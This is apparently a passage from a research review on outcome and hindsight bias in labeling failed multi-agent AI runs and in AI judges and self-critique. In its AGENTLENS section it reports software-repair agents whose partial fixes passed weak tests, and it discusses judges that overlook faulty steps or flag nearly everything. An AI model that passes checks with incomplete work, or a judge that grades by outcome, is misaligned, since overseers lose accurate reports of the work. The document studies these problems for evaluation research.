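In the first round, three experts split the logs equally. For each log, they named one responsible agent, one step where that agent went wrong, and the reason, and marked the label as certain or uncertain. In the second round, the three discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. In the third, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any discrepancies until they agreed. The three spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per log.

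In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert. When they voted on each other's uncertain labels, they initially disagreed about 20% of the time. That figure excludes the confident labels, which a second expert reviewed only in the third round, when the first expert's answer was already visible.

All three experts knew that every run had failed. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they also saw the correct answer to each question. The logs recorded what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received, which matter for judging ex ante quality. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably locate the failure from such logs. For an expert in that position, as for a physician with a thin case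 summary, the bad result is fair evidence of a mistake somewhere but doesn't help much in finding it.

The label is supposed to mark the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. The definition combines a judgment about quality (the action was a mistake) with a claim about consequences (fixing it would have made the run succeed). The experts could not test the second part, so they read the log and imagined how the run would have gone with the mistake corrected.

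The written instructions also differ from the definition. Under the instructions, the expert picks the agent that made the most serious mistake and then that agent's first mistake. Suppose a browsing agent misreads a date at step 3 and a coding agent writes a badly broken program at step 8. If correcting the date would have fixed the whole run, the right label under the definition is step 3, but an expert who follows the instructions and thinks the program was the worse mistake will choose step 8.

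### Failures without a mistake

Who&When experts were instructed to "decide one single agent" even when no agent had made an obvious mistake. They could record doubt but still had to name an agent and a step, whereas the anesthesiologists who reviewed malpractice cases could answer "appropriate" or "impossible to judge".

A run can fail without any mistake. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each a sensible choice that works 95% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the result. All ten work in about 60% of runs, so the other 40% fail through bad luck. An expert who must blame one step will probably choose the one that failed. The label then marks a sensible choice as an error, and a model trained on it learns to do the same.

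Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs, all from one hand-built system, and doubted 14 of them, some for more than one reason. In 7 of the 14, they found no clear error at the labeled step. In 9, the system had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have had its own decisive error. In 5, they couldn't divide the blame between two agents, and a label can name only one. In one run, the planning agent told the browsing agent to pick a year in an online calendar that had no way to select a year, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem, so either agent could be blamed.

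Five of the labels they did not doubt point to a step where a content filter blocked the request to the language model. The block may well have ended the run, but it isn't an agent's bad decision. With the 7, that makes 12 of the 29 labels that identify no clear reasoning mistake.

Ma and colleagues also compared the labels with the answers of two language models that had been given the logs. GPT-4o's answers matched 44% of the labels the researchers trusted and 24% of those they doubted, while GPT-5's matched 53% and 7%. This suggests that bad labels make AI judges look worse than they are, though the percentages are rough because each group had only 14 or 15 runs. The researchers also reviewed the labels after seeing where the models' answers differed from them, so they may have been quicker to doubt a label that the models had missed. Because they knew the runs had failed, their review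 can't show which steps would have looked fine in a successful run.

### Later datasets

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement that each failure have a single cause. Three experts, hired through a freelancing website after interviews and a trial task, labelled its dataset, MP-Bench. Each expert independently went through every step of 289 logs, marked whether it had contributed to the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done. The paper reports that the experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

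The researchers treat disagreement among the three experts as legitimate and keep every answer. One expert may expect the system to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The researchers rank steps for repair by how many experts marked them. This is more honest than forcing a consensus, and it lets an expert say that a step was reasonable. But the outcome still influences the labels, because all three experts were looking for the cause of a known failure. Their descriptions of what the agent should have done are especially prone to hindsight bias, since they have already read which approaches failed.

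Chen and colleagues returned to labeling one component and one step for their dataset, TraceElephant, but gave the annotators much fuller logs, which include everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. They collected 380 runs. Three annotators with experience building such systems labeled the 220 runs that failed, in the same three rounds as for Who&When, and the 160 successful runs got no error labels.

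To measure agreement in the first round, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so alpha is on the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. If any mismatch counts as full disagreement and two annotators would choose different steps by chance in 95% of runs, an alpha of 0.64 means that they actually chose different steps in about 34% of runs. Chen and colleagues divided the runs evenly among the annotators and don't state how many runs more than one person labeled, so the amount of data behind these figures is unclear. Some of the agreement may also come from the annotators' shared knowledge of the failure, as with case reviewers.

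TraceElephant also defines the failing step differently, as the first point after which failure was inevitable, given what each agent was responsible for. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and another agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 7. Under the Who&When definition, the failing step is step 5, because correcting it would have saved the run. Under the TraceElephant definition, it is step 7, because the system could still have recovered until then. A model trained on both datasets would get contradictory labels for the same conduct, even if nobody was biased.

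AI judges have since taken over much of the labeling. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,496 failed runs and had three language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) each name the step that caused the failure. All the models that gave a valid answer agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People decided only the remaining 384, about a quarter. Voting removes errors that only one judge makes, but it doesn't remove a tendency to find fault that the judges share.

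The 1,044 successful runs in the same dataset have no error labels, because under Jin and colleagues' definition a successful run has no root cause. They acknowledge that a step other than the root cause may contain an error. But their method measures how far each new step is from the average step in successful runs, so careless steps that happened to do no harm become part of the standard.

| Dataset | Failed runs | Source of the labels | What each label names |
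|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Three experts, by consensus | One agent and one step |
| MP-Bench | 289 | Three experts, each separately | Any number of steps |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Three experts, by consensus | One component and one step |
| ReCast-2K | 1,496 | Votes of three AI judges, with people deciding 384 runs | One step |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | The researchers' own planted errors | One agent, one step and the type of error |

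According to Jin and colleagues, the last dataset in the table was built by taking successful runs, planting one error in each, and keeping only the runs that then failed. Nobody has to guess whether an error exists or where it is. But the dataset leaves out planted errors from which the system recovered, so a model trained on it learns only from mistakes that had consequences.

Planted errors are also much easier to find. Jin and colleagues' method picked the right step in 91% of test runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 45% and 33% in the two parts of Who&When. Part of the gap arises because they trained the method on other runs from Who&When Pro for the Who&When Pro test, but on their own collection for the two Who&When tests. Planted errors may also be more conspicuous than natural ones, and some of the human labels the method failed to match are probably wrong.

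### Mathematics

Earlier datasets of step labels came from mathematics, where knowing the answer is less of a problem. The labelers of OpenAI's 2023 collection saw the reference answer on their screens, but they marked each line separately and could approve all of them. ProcessBench, in which human experts located the errors in mathematical solutions, also allows for solutions with no errors. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model tested on it must find the earliest wrong step or confirm that the whole solution is correct. Both datasets predate most work on agents, but the option to answer "no error" is still worth copying because it at least lets a labeler disagree with the outcome.

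Labelers of mathematics also have a firmer basis for disagreeing, since they can check a line of algebra without knowing the answer. Whether an agent should have tried a second website depends on what the agent could have expected to find there, and a labeler who knows the first website was a dead end will find it hard to judge what the agent could have expected.

### Labels computed from results

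Instead of using human labelers, developers can generate repeated continuations from each step and score the step by the share that reach the known answer. These scores can be too high or too low.

In the earlier problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, the correct line is 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and the answer is 14. Continuing from the mistaken line 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 gives 7. A model that checks this result may notice that it makes the fraction 7/14, or 1/2, then start again and reach 14. If six of eight continuations do this, the wrong line gets a high score of 0.75, which is a false positive.

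A false negative can occur when the line is correct but the model that continues from it is weak. Suppose that model reaches 14 only 20% of the time. The correct line then scores 0.20 on average, far below the wrong line in the first example. There is also about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the correct line scores zero.

Some of this is sampling noise. If the true success rate from a step is 50%, the score's standard deviation is about 18 percentage points with eight continuations and about 6 with 64. More continuations make the score more precise, but they don't fix either example, because the wrong line's score converges to 0.75 and the correct line's to 0.20. A better model might raise both scores, since it recovers from more mistakes and fails less often after a correct step. The same line can therefore get a different label when a developer upgrades the model.

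These errors differ from outcome bias, because one unlucky ending hardly affects an average over many. The calculation also can't have hindsight bias, since it involves no judgment of how the step looked beforehand. Hiding the outcome might remove a reviewer's bias, but it can't fix the calculation's errors, because the calculation uses only outcomes. A reviewer can also read the line 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 and see that it is wrong, however the solution ends.

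#### Running an agent again

Developers can test an agent's steps in a similar way by changing one and letting the system continue. Ma and colleagues did this with failed runs of two kinds of system, using software that picks a suspected faulty step, rewrites the plan or instruction there, and reruns the system from that point. The reruns succeeded for 18% to 28% of failed attempts at web and file tasks, and for 49% of failures on a set of mathematics problems. They showed whether the suspected step was to blame in only 30% to 60% of cases, because the system sometimes did not follow the new instruction or lacked the tools to carry it out.

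The results are also evidence against each run having one decisive error. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each make the same failed run succeed. Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem in their tests, where even a good correction might not make a long run succeed. For this reason, and because many failures came from the design of the whole system, they checked only the three steps after a correction.

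A rescue doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake, either. The part of Ma and colleagues' software that writes the correction has access to the right answer. If its new instruction succeeds, then a better instruction existed, but a careful agent without the answer might have had no reason to think of it. The test measures whether a step mattered to the result, so someone still has to judge whether the step was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time.

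Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, think such tests should be the norm. They argue that people reading a finished log cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it, even if they don't know the result. They cite a 2025 catalogue of failure types, which reports that one type, inadequate checking, was also frequent in successful runs. An annotator who sees only failures could not notice this. Yet the tests are rare. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models go through 41 papers on agent failures, one model found a single paper that restored a run at an intermediate point and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

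Their argument is convincing when a label marks a step as the cause of a failure. It is weaker when a label marks a step as unsound, because a reader can often verify that from the log, as with a line of algebra. Much of the trouble with Who&When comes from asking annotators for both judgments in one label.

Running a system again can itself introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment, where tools failed at random. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers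 that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every discrepancy.

None of these discrepancies changed whether the task succeeded, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how much the discrepancies would affect a real agent. Still, the five copies agreed perfectly and were all wrong, as can happen with case reviewers, and only a comparison with the original run revealed the error.

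### Runs that passed with poor work

All the agent datasets in the table label failures, so they can't show how much bad work still produces good results. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined this in agents that repair real software, using 1,815 runs by eight language models on 47 repair tasks. A run passes if the repaired program passes its tests, and 1,136 of the runs did.

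Software alone graded these runs. It sorted each action into exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping, and merged several passing runs of the same task into a branching map of routes that had worked. It then scored each run from 0 to 100 by how much of such a map it covered and how orderly its progress was, leaving the run itself out of the map. Passing the tests added 10 points. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run that scores below 47 a "Lucky Pass", and 122 runs (10.7%) met that definition. They took the cutoff from an earlier set of runs, where roughly that value on a similar score best separated passes from failures, so a Lucky Pass passed the tests but scored more like a failed run.

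In 42 of the 122 runs, the agent had tried one thing after another until something worked. In another 41, it had repaired only part of the problem and the tests were too weak to detect this, so the outcome was not as good as it appeared. But 15 had taken an unusual route that Sahoo and colleagues consider valid. Without those, the share falls to 9.4%. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

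Outcomes still influence the method, because its map of good practice contains only runs that passed. If most successful agents share a bad habit, the map will include it, and the software won't count it as waste. Five software engineers and two language models checked the sorting of actions into stages, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.933), but that is little evidence that the final grades are right.

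About 55% of the 679 failed runs scored 40 or more. With the 10 points for passing, the same work would have scored at least 50 and been graded "Solid" or better. Most of these runs probably do contain a local error, since the repair didn't work, but an annotator asked to explain the failure might easily fault much more of the work than that.

These differences matter for training because, as Sahoo and colleagues note, several collections of repair runs select examples by whether they passed. A developer who trains on such a collection teaches the model lucky repairs along with careful ones and leaves out good work that narrowly failed.

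### Annotators who don't know the result

None of these projects compared human annotators who knew how a run ended with annotators who didn't. The experts who labeled Who&When, MP-Bench and TraceElephant all knew they were explaining failures, and the engineers in the study by Sahoo and colleagues only sorted single actions into stages. Their labels therefore can't be used to measure the outcome effect when people review AI work. The size of the effect among doctors is at best a rough guide, because annotators often have a fuller record but are also told to find a culprit. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did vary whether AI judges saw the correct answer, but they report no such comparison for the people whose labels they used to score those judges.

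## Experiments that show or hide the outcome from AI judges

AI judges allow cleaner experiments on outcome knowledge than human reviewers do. Unlike Baron and Hershey's participants, a language model starts each session with no memory of how it rated the other version of a case. A researcher can therefore show a judge the same trajectory twice, changing only one line of the prompt, and attribute any consistent difference in the verdicts to that line.

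### Telling the judge whether the work passed

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, ran such an experiment on AI agents that write software tests. Each agent received a real program with a bug and had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once it was fixed. The agents couldn't see the fix. Three small language models made 1,255 attempts at 158 of these tasks.

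Any developer could see the immediate result of each attempt, which was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty program. The test did so in 722 attempts. The researchers hid the later result, whether the test was useful, from both the agents and the judges. A test counted as useful if it passed after the real repair but still failed after an unrelated change to the program. Only 208 tests were useful, all of them among the 722.

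The main judge, Qwen3-32B, read each trajectory and rated the quality of five aspects of the work from 1 to 5. The researchers did not ask it for a prediction. They used AUC to measure how well the average rating separated useful tests from the rest. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the judge saw | AUC | Change (95% interval) |
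|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | 0.728 | |
| The trajectory and the real repair | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to 0.043) |
| The trajectory without the tools' output | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to 0.050) |
| The trajectory and the immediate result | 0.831 | +0.103 (0.061 to 0.149) |

Telling the judge the immediate result changed its ratings far more than leaving it only the agent's own account, with all the files and error messages the agent had worked from hidden. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring also gained 0.071 from being told the result.

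Much of this shift could be legitimate, because a judge asked to predict usefulness should use the result, and a test that doesn't run can't be useful. All the useful tests were among the 722, while 533 of the 1,047 unsuccessful attempts fell outside that group. A score that only repeated the immediate result would therefore have an AUC of about 0.75, slightly better than the judge's AUC from the trajectory alone.

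This judge, however, had instructions to rate the work. A test that didn't run may well reflect poor work, so some change in the ratings would be fair even under those instructions. AUC can't show whether the change was too large, because it depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if the judge had marked every attempt a point lower. The experiment shows that the result strongly influenced the judge, but it doesn't measure outcome bias.

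The outcome's influence on ratings is a problem for developers who already have a pass or fail result and want a process score that adds information to it. Yan and colleagues found that ratings made with knowledge of the result did not clearly improve a prediction based on the blind ratings and the result itself. A developer who combined the non-blind ratings with the result would count the result twice.

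Among the 722 tests that ran and failed, 42.0% of those with above-median blind ratings were useful, compared with 17.2% of the others. But across all attempts, adding blind ratings to a prediction based on the immediate result and the cost of the run raised its AUC by only 0.050. The gain fell to 0.020 when the prediction also used eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read. Ratings from four smaller judges brought no clear improvement even without those counts, so hiding the result from a judge isn't enough to make it good at assessing the work.

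### Judges that see only the final reply

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, reversed the usual vignette experiment by changing the process and keeping the reported result the same. At a simulated customer-service desk, a scripted agent handled refund requests correctly. Software then put one error into each copy of some of its runs, which gave 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer stayed the same even though, for example, the agent had paid a refund without first checking that the customer was entitled to it.

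One judge, the mid-sized model Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Depending on the type of error, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs that contained an error but had the same reply as the correct original. These rates don't show that it detected errors, because it read identical text for the correct originals and flagged them just as often. It objected to 13 of the 17 correct runs that ended in a full-price refund, but to none of the 50 correct runs in three scenarios where the agent rightly refused to pay, such as when the return period had expired.

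The same model did much better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, flagging all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. It would probably do worse on real work, since planted errors are easier to find. In 60 runs where a language model replaced the scripted agent, a rule-based check found problems in 13, and a judge with the same instructions flagged only 6 of those.

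Mohammadi also tested the effect of the judge's instructions separately from the information it was given. A judge that was shown every step but told to assess only the reply flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their correct originals, compared with 100 points for the judge that checked each step. The judge told to assess only the reply caught every refund that the agent paid without the check or in the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool. Showing a judge every step is therefore not enough if its instructions direct it to the result.

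The judge that saw only the reply had no other evidence, so it wasn't showing outcome bias. A developer who took its approval as a verdict on the whole run would be making the mistake. A judge comes closer to outcome bias when it sees a faulty step and ignores it because the answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias of AI judges, called "fallacy oversight". Mohammadi's experiment isn't clear evidence of such a bias in the model, because the instructions to assess only the reply encouraged that behaviour.

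The comparison with correct originals also helps identify judges that flag almost everything. A smaller judge in the same study flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. On a dataset that contained only failures, as most human-labelled datasets do, it would have seemed to detect 99% of the failures.

### Showing the judge what happened next

A judge that doesn't know the final result may still see the steps that followed the one it is judging. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tested how much those later steps matter. Their agents searched a program for the files that needed changing to fix a reported problem. The researchers kept the judge model and its scoring instructions the same and varied only whether the judge could see what came after the step it was scoring.

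In 70 runs, the judge placed the blame later when it saw the later steps, by an average of 53.7% of the run's length, or about eleven steps in a run of twenty. The blamed step moved later in 59 runs, did not change in 10 and moved earlier in one. Three judge models, compared on 23 of the runs, all placed the blame later, by averages of 53%, 43% and 39% of the run's length.

He and colleagues call this a bias because the later steps are partly consequences of the step under review. A finished run shows only one continuation, which also depends on later luck, so only reruns from that step could isolate its effect. Suppose an agent overlooks the right file at step 4, and at step 15 the file's name happens to appear in an unrelated error message. A judge that stops reading at step 4 can see that the oversight made success less likely, but one that reads the whole run sees the agent recover and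 may conclude that the oversight hardly mattered.

The experiment can't show which verdict was right, because nobody knew which step had mattered in each run. The researchers tried to find out by continuing runs from 190 intermediate points, 1,901 times in all, but no step's effect could be distinguished from chance after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

In 90% of runs, the judge that saw everything picked a step that opened or revealed a file that needed changing, although only 41% of all steps did so. Among these steps, it tended to pick late ones. This is a sensible way to find where a run's outcome was decided, but a poor way to find a bad decision. Seeing later steps shouldn't change a judge's verdict on whether a step was reasonable at the time, unless they reveal something about what the agent already knew.

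#### When later steps correct the judge

Seeing later steps can also correct a judge's mistake about how good a decision was when it was made. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated household in which an agent types commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet. They asked six models whether each action had helped to achieve the goal. The judges saw either the steps up to that action or the whole run, with no label showing whether the run had succeeded. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, that JEV gave for one run. JEV is a commercial model that answers questions with choices or probabilities instead of text.

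| Action | Seeing the run up to the action | Also seeing the immediate response | Seeing the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When JEV couldn't see what followed, it gave a high score to putting away a cold mug and a low score to opening the microwave. The rest of the run showed how the steps were connected, and with it in view JEV scored opening the microwave higher and putting away the cold mug lower. This shift is not hindsight bias, because the task asked for a heated mug, so opening the microwave was sensible from the start. A better judge would have scored it highly without seeing the heating. JEV also didn't raise every score just because the run ended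 well, since a pointless second look kept its low score.

In a wider comparison, Liu and colleagues collected situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool, and had six models score its next action. The average score JEV gave rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it saw the whole run, and the other five models' averages also rose. But all of these runs had succeeded. Even with the success label removed, a model that saw the whole run could see the heated mug reach the cabinet, so some of the increase could be credit for a good result.

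The wording of the question strongly affected JEV's scores. When JEV saw the whole run and was asked after each action whether the task would succeed, actions that completed part of the task scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the action had helped, the gap was 0.36. Once the ending is visible, a question about success has the same answer at every step, which leads the judge to grade each step by the final result.

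The effect carried over to training when Liu and colleagues added JEV's scores to the reward for a small language model learning the household tasks. Trained only on rewards for results, the model completed 72.8% of tasks. When JEV scored whole runs, the model completed 82.9% if JEV judged whether actions helped, but only 69.3% if JEV judged whether the task would succeed. When JEV scored partial runs, the figures were 78.3% and 79.0% respectively. Hindsight therefore produced both the best and the worst model, depending on the question. In a simulated online shop, scoring whole runs on whether actions helped again produced the best model, with 71.4% success, compared with 56.8% when training used only rewards for results.

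These results support showing a judge the whole run when the aim is to train an agent that succeeds more often. They don't show that hindsight produces fair critiques of single decisions, because a judge asked whether an action helped will also reward luck. Suppose an agent must find a mug that is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards. All four are equally good first choices, but the judge would credit only the one that held the mug. If the mug's position varies from run to run, this luck averages out over training, but it remains in a critique of one run. The household is also unusually predictable, since a microwave there always heats a mug, whereas sound decisions often fail in less predictable settings.

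### Lessons written after a chance failure

Some AI agents now critique their own work by recording a lesson after a run and reading it before a later one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether bad luck in one run produces lessons that lead to bad decisions in later runs.

The study used 256 invented situations, each a recurring job such as sending invoices, with two tools that differed only in reliability. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The researcher scripted a previous run in which the agent had used either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision), and assigned it a success or a failure. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, which was either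 the lesson or an irrelevant fact, and chose a tool for the next run. The table gives the average over 11 models.

| Previous run | Chose the worse tool after reading the lesson | Chose the worse tool after reading an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, success | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, chance failure | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, lucky success | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failure | 0.0% | 0.1% |

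Models hardly ever abandoned the better tool after a chance failure alone, but they did so in more than one in nine cases when they also read a lesson about the failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read the lesson from the failure chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

Switching tools after a failure isn't always a mistake, because the failure might mean the tool is still broken. Nakayashiki therefore stated in half of the logs that failures were independent, one-off events, which made switching clearly wrong. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those logs and about 18 points in the other half, which lacked that statement.

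Even those 18 points are hard to justify from the evidence. Suppose the better tool normally works 87% of the time and the worse one 60%, and that a lasting fault would make the better tool certain to fail again. Switching would then be the better choice only if the chance of a lasting fault were above 31%. Models given the irrelevant note had the same log and the same information about the failure, and they almost never switched. The lesson added no new observation about either tool, but models were told only that their notes came from earlier runs, so it could reasonably be read as drawing on wider experience.

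The models behind this average differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after a chance failure and the lesson drawn from it, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". This kind of outcome bias is therefore not inevitable in current language models.

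The instructions for writing lessons probably contributed. They came from ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents that uses different instructions after successes and failures. The failure instructions call for recovery procedures, which implies that something needs fixing, much as annotators of failed runs have to name a cause. In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints as examples, the advice was to switch tools after an error *within* a run, but the agent reading the lesson applied it to the first choice of the next run.

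Adding three sentences that asked the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% when the instructions were the same after either outcome and let the writer say that nothing needed to change. That version made two changes at once, so the study can't show which mattered more.

Lucky successes had almost no effect, unlike in the experiments with emergency physicians, where good outcomes made poor care look acceptable. But Nakayashiki recorded which tool the model chose next, not how it graded the earlier decision, so a lesson could have included praise for a lucky choice without leading the model to repeat it.

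### How much a completed case reveals

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much easier it is to identify the important facts in a medical case once all the findings are known. In the foresight condition, the language model GPT-5.5 started with limited information about a patient and requested more, one item at a time. After three requests, it gave the correct diagnosis in 33.1% of 181 cases. In the hindsight condition, the model first read the completed case, without the correct diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. A fresh session that received the top three gave the correct diagnosis in 73.5% of cases.

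Some of this 40-point gap arose because the foresight model collected fewer facts. Some of its requests repeated earlier ones or were for information the case didn't contain, so three requests produced an average of 2.09 new facts. When the hindsight model was limited to the same number of facts in each case, its accuracy was 63.0%. About 10 points of the gap therefore came from the number of facts and 30 from which facts the model collected. Offering the foresight model a menu of possible requests didn't help. With twelve requests, its accuracy rose to 52.5%, still below the 77.3% in the hindsight condition.

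The gap measures an advantage that reviewers have over the doctors they review. Once the results are in, a reviewer can see which test mattered, but beforehand it was one of many the doctor might have ordered. The gap isn't hindsight bias, because nobody judged an earlier decision.

The model's performance in foresight isn't a standard of reasonable care, because some of its requests were poor, and about a quarter of them returned a fact it already had. The figures also cover only cases that the model could diagnose from the complete record, so the gap could differ for harder ones.

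### Hindsight bias and outcomes the model remembers

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. They gave each model pairs of business scenarios that differed only in a detail meant to trigger the bias, and converted the difference between its answers into a score from −1 to 1. The average score for hindsight bias was 0.33, which is the score that answers of 6 and 4 would give in the simplest version of the formula. The 20 models' scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.53, while answers chosen at random scored 0.01.

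These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how large the bias is in current ones. Nakayashiki cites two studies that are closer to reviewing past decisions. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline instead of only the earlier part, though part of that shift could be fair inference.

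All these tests depend on the model not knowing the outcome when the prompt leaves it out, but the model may have learned the outcome of a historical event in training. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) examined this problem with 258 monthly summaries of US economic data from 2005 to 2026. Each summary contained only figures available at the time, and 15 models used them to forecast whether markets would rise or fall. Jia measured how much more often each model forecast a fall in crisis months, such as October 2008, than in calm years.

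Adding the date to an otherwise undated summary significantly raised this difference in all six models from 2026, by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B. The difference should have changed little if the models were relying on the figures. The date had no such effect in the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. The study doesn't establish what changed in training between those generations.

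Jia also put false dates on the summaries to separate fair use of the date, as help in interpreting the figures, from memory of what happened. A false date that the figures contradict should have little effect on a model that uses dates only for interpretation, but the forecasts followed the false dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by false date than by true date. The model forecast a crash because of the label "2008", whatever the economy in the summary looked like. This is a clear error, although in forecasts rather than verdicts on past decisions.

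A model reviewing an investment made in September 2008 could be influenced in the same way, even if the prompt included nothing after the day of the decision. The same could happen with a well-known malpractice case or a published case report. Removing the date would help but might not be enough. Jia writes that masking "removes the trigger, not the knowledge", and GPT-5.4-mini responded more strongly to other clues about the period than to the date. Telling a model to disregard what it knows is a different remedy and has its own problems.

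The problem may also affect some of the experiments on AI judges. The programming tasks that Yan and colleagues and He and colleagues used come from public software projects, so the judges may have seen some of the repairs in training. This could be one reason why showing the judge the repair made no clear difference in the software-testing study, though nobody has tested this. Nakayashiki's study avoids the problem because its tools were invented, so no model could have learned in advance how they would perform.

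Researchers can also use cases from after a model's training, but the cutoff dates that makers publish don't reliably show where its knowledge ends. Jia estimated each model's cutoff from when it stopped being able to recall market outcomes. Of the seven models with both an estimated and a published cutoff, the estimate was up to eight months earlier for five, the same for one and a month later for one. The estimates for different models were up to 22 months apart, so one judge may already know the outcome of a case that another does not.

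## Tests of remedies and the case for feedback given with hindsight

The easiest remedy for outcome bias is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome. How well this works seems to depend on the reason they are given for ignoring it.

### Warnings and instructions

*Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. The test for negligence was whether the foreseeable chance of flooding exceeded 10%. Among people who had not heard of any flood, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Among those who knew a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent for not taking them. An instruction to avoid hindsight bias lowered this only to 56%.

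*Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002) reports an experiment on instructions given to people evaluating an auditor in a lawsuit. A plain warning that knowing the outcome can bias an evaluation had only a weak effect. Two other instructions reduced the outcome effect significantly. One stressed that judging by the outcome is an error of reasoning, and the other how serious the evaluation was.

A plain warning may fail because it depends on evaluators already wanting to set the outcome aside. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, the average participant thought outcomes *should* count, and someone with that belief has no reason to act on a warning. The instruction about seriousness worked, which suggests that motivation matters too. Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, proposed that jurors feel bad when they learn that an audit failed and treat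 the feeling as information about how much the auditor is to blame.

A smaller outcome effect isn't always an improvement. Peecher and Piercey found that some evaluators already react too little to a bad outcome. The outcome is also fair evidence for a reviewer who has only a brief case summary. The instruction suits reviewers who have nearly all the information the decision-maker had.

### Taking the junior's perspective

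Brazel and colleagues had failed to reduce the outcome effect by explaining a junior auditor's budget overrun. Brown and Millar had more success in *A matter of perspective* (2023), where they asked supervising auditors to imagine themselves in a junior's position before evaluating the junior's work. According to Mitchael's *A Mile in Their Shoes*, the prompt encouraged supervisors to think about the challenges the junior had faced and write a few notes. A control group evaluated the work as usual.

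The conference version of the paper, *A Matter of Perspective*, reports that the prompt raised supervisors' ratings of a junior whose skepticism was appropriate but uncovered no material misstatement. Supervisors who received the prompt were also equally likely to rate the junior "above expectations" whether or not the skepticism had uncovered a misstatement. The second result matters more because a prompt that only made supervisors more lenient could raise every rating without closing the gap between juniors who found a misstatement and those who did not.

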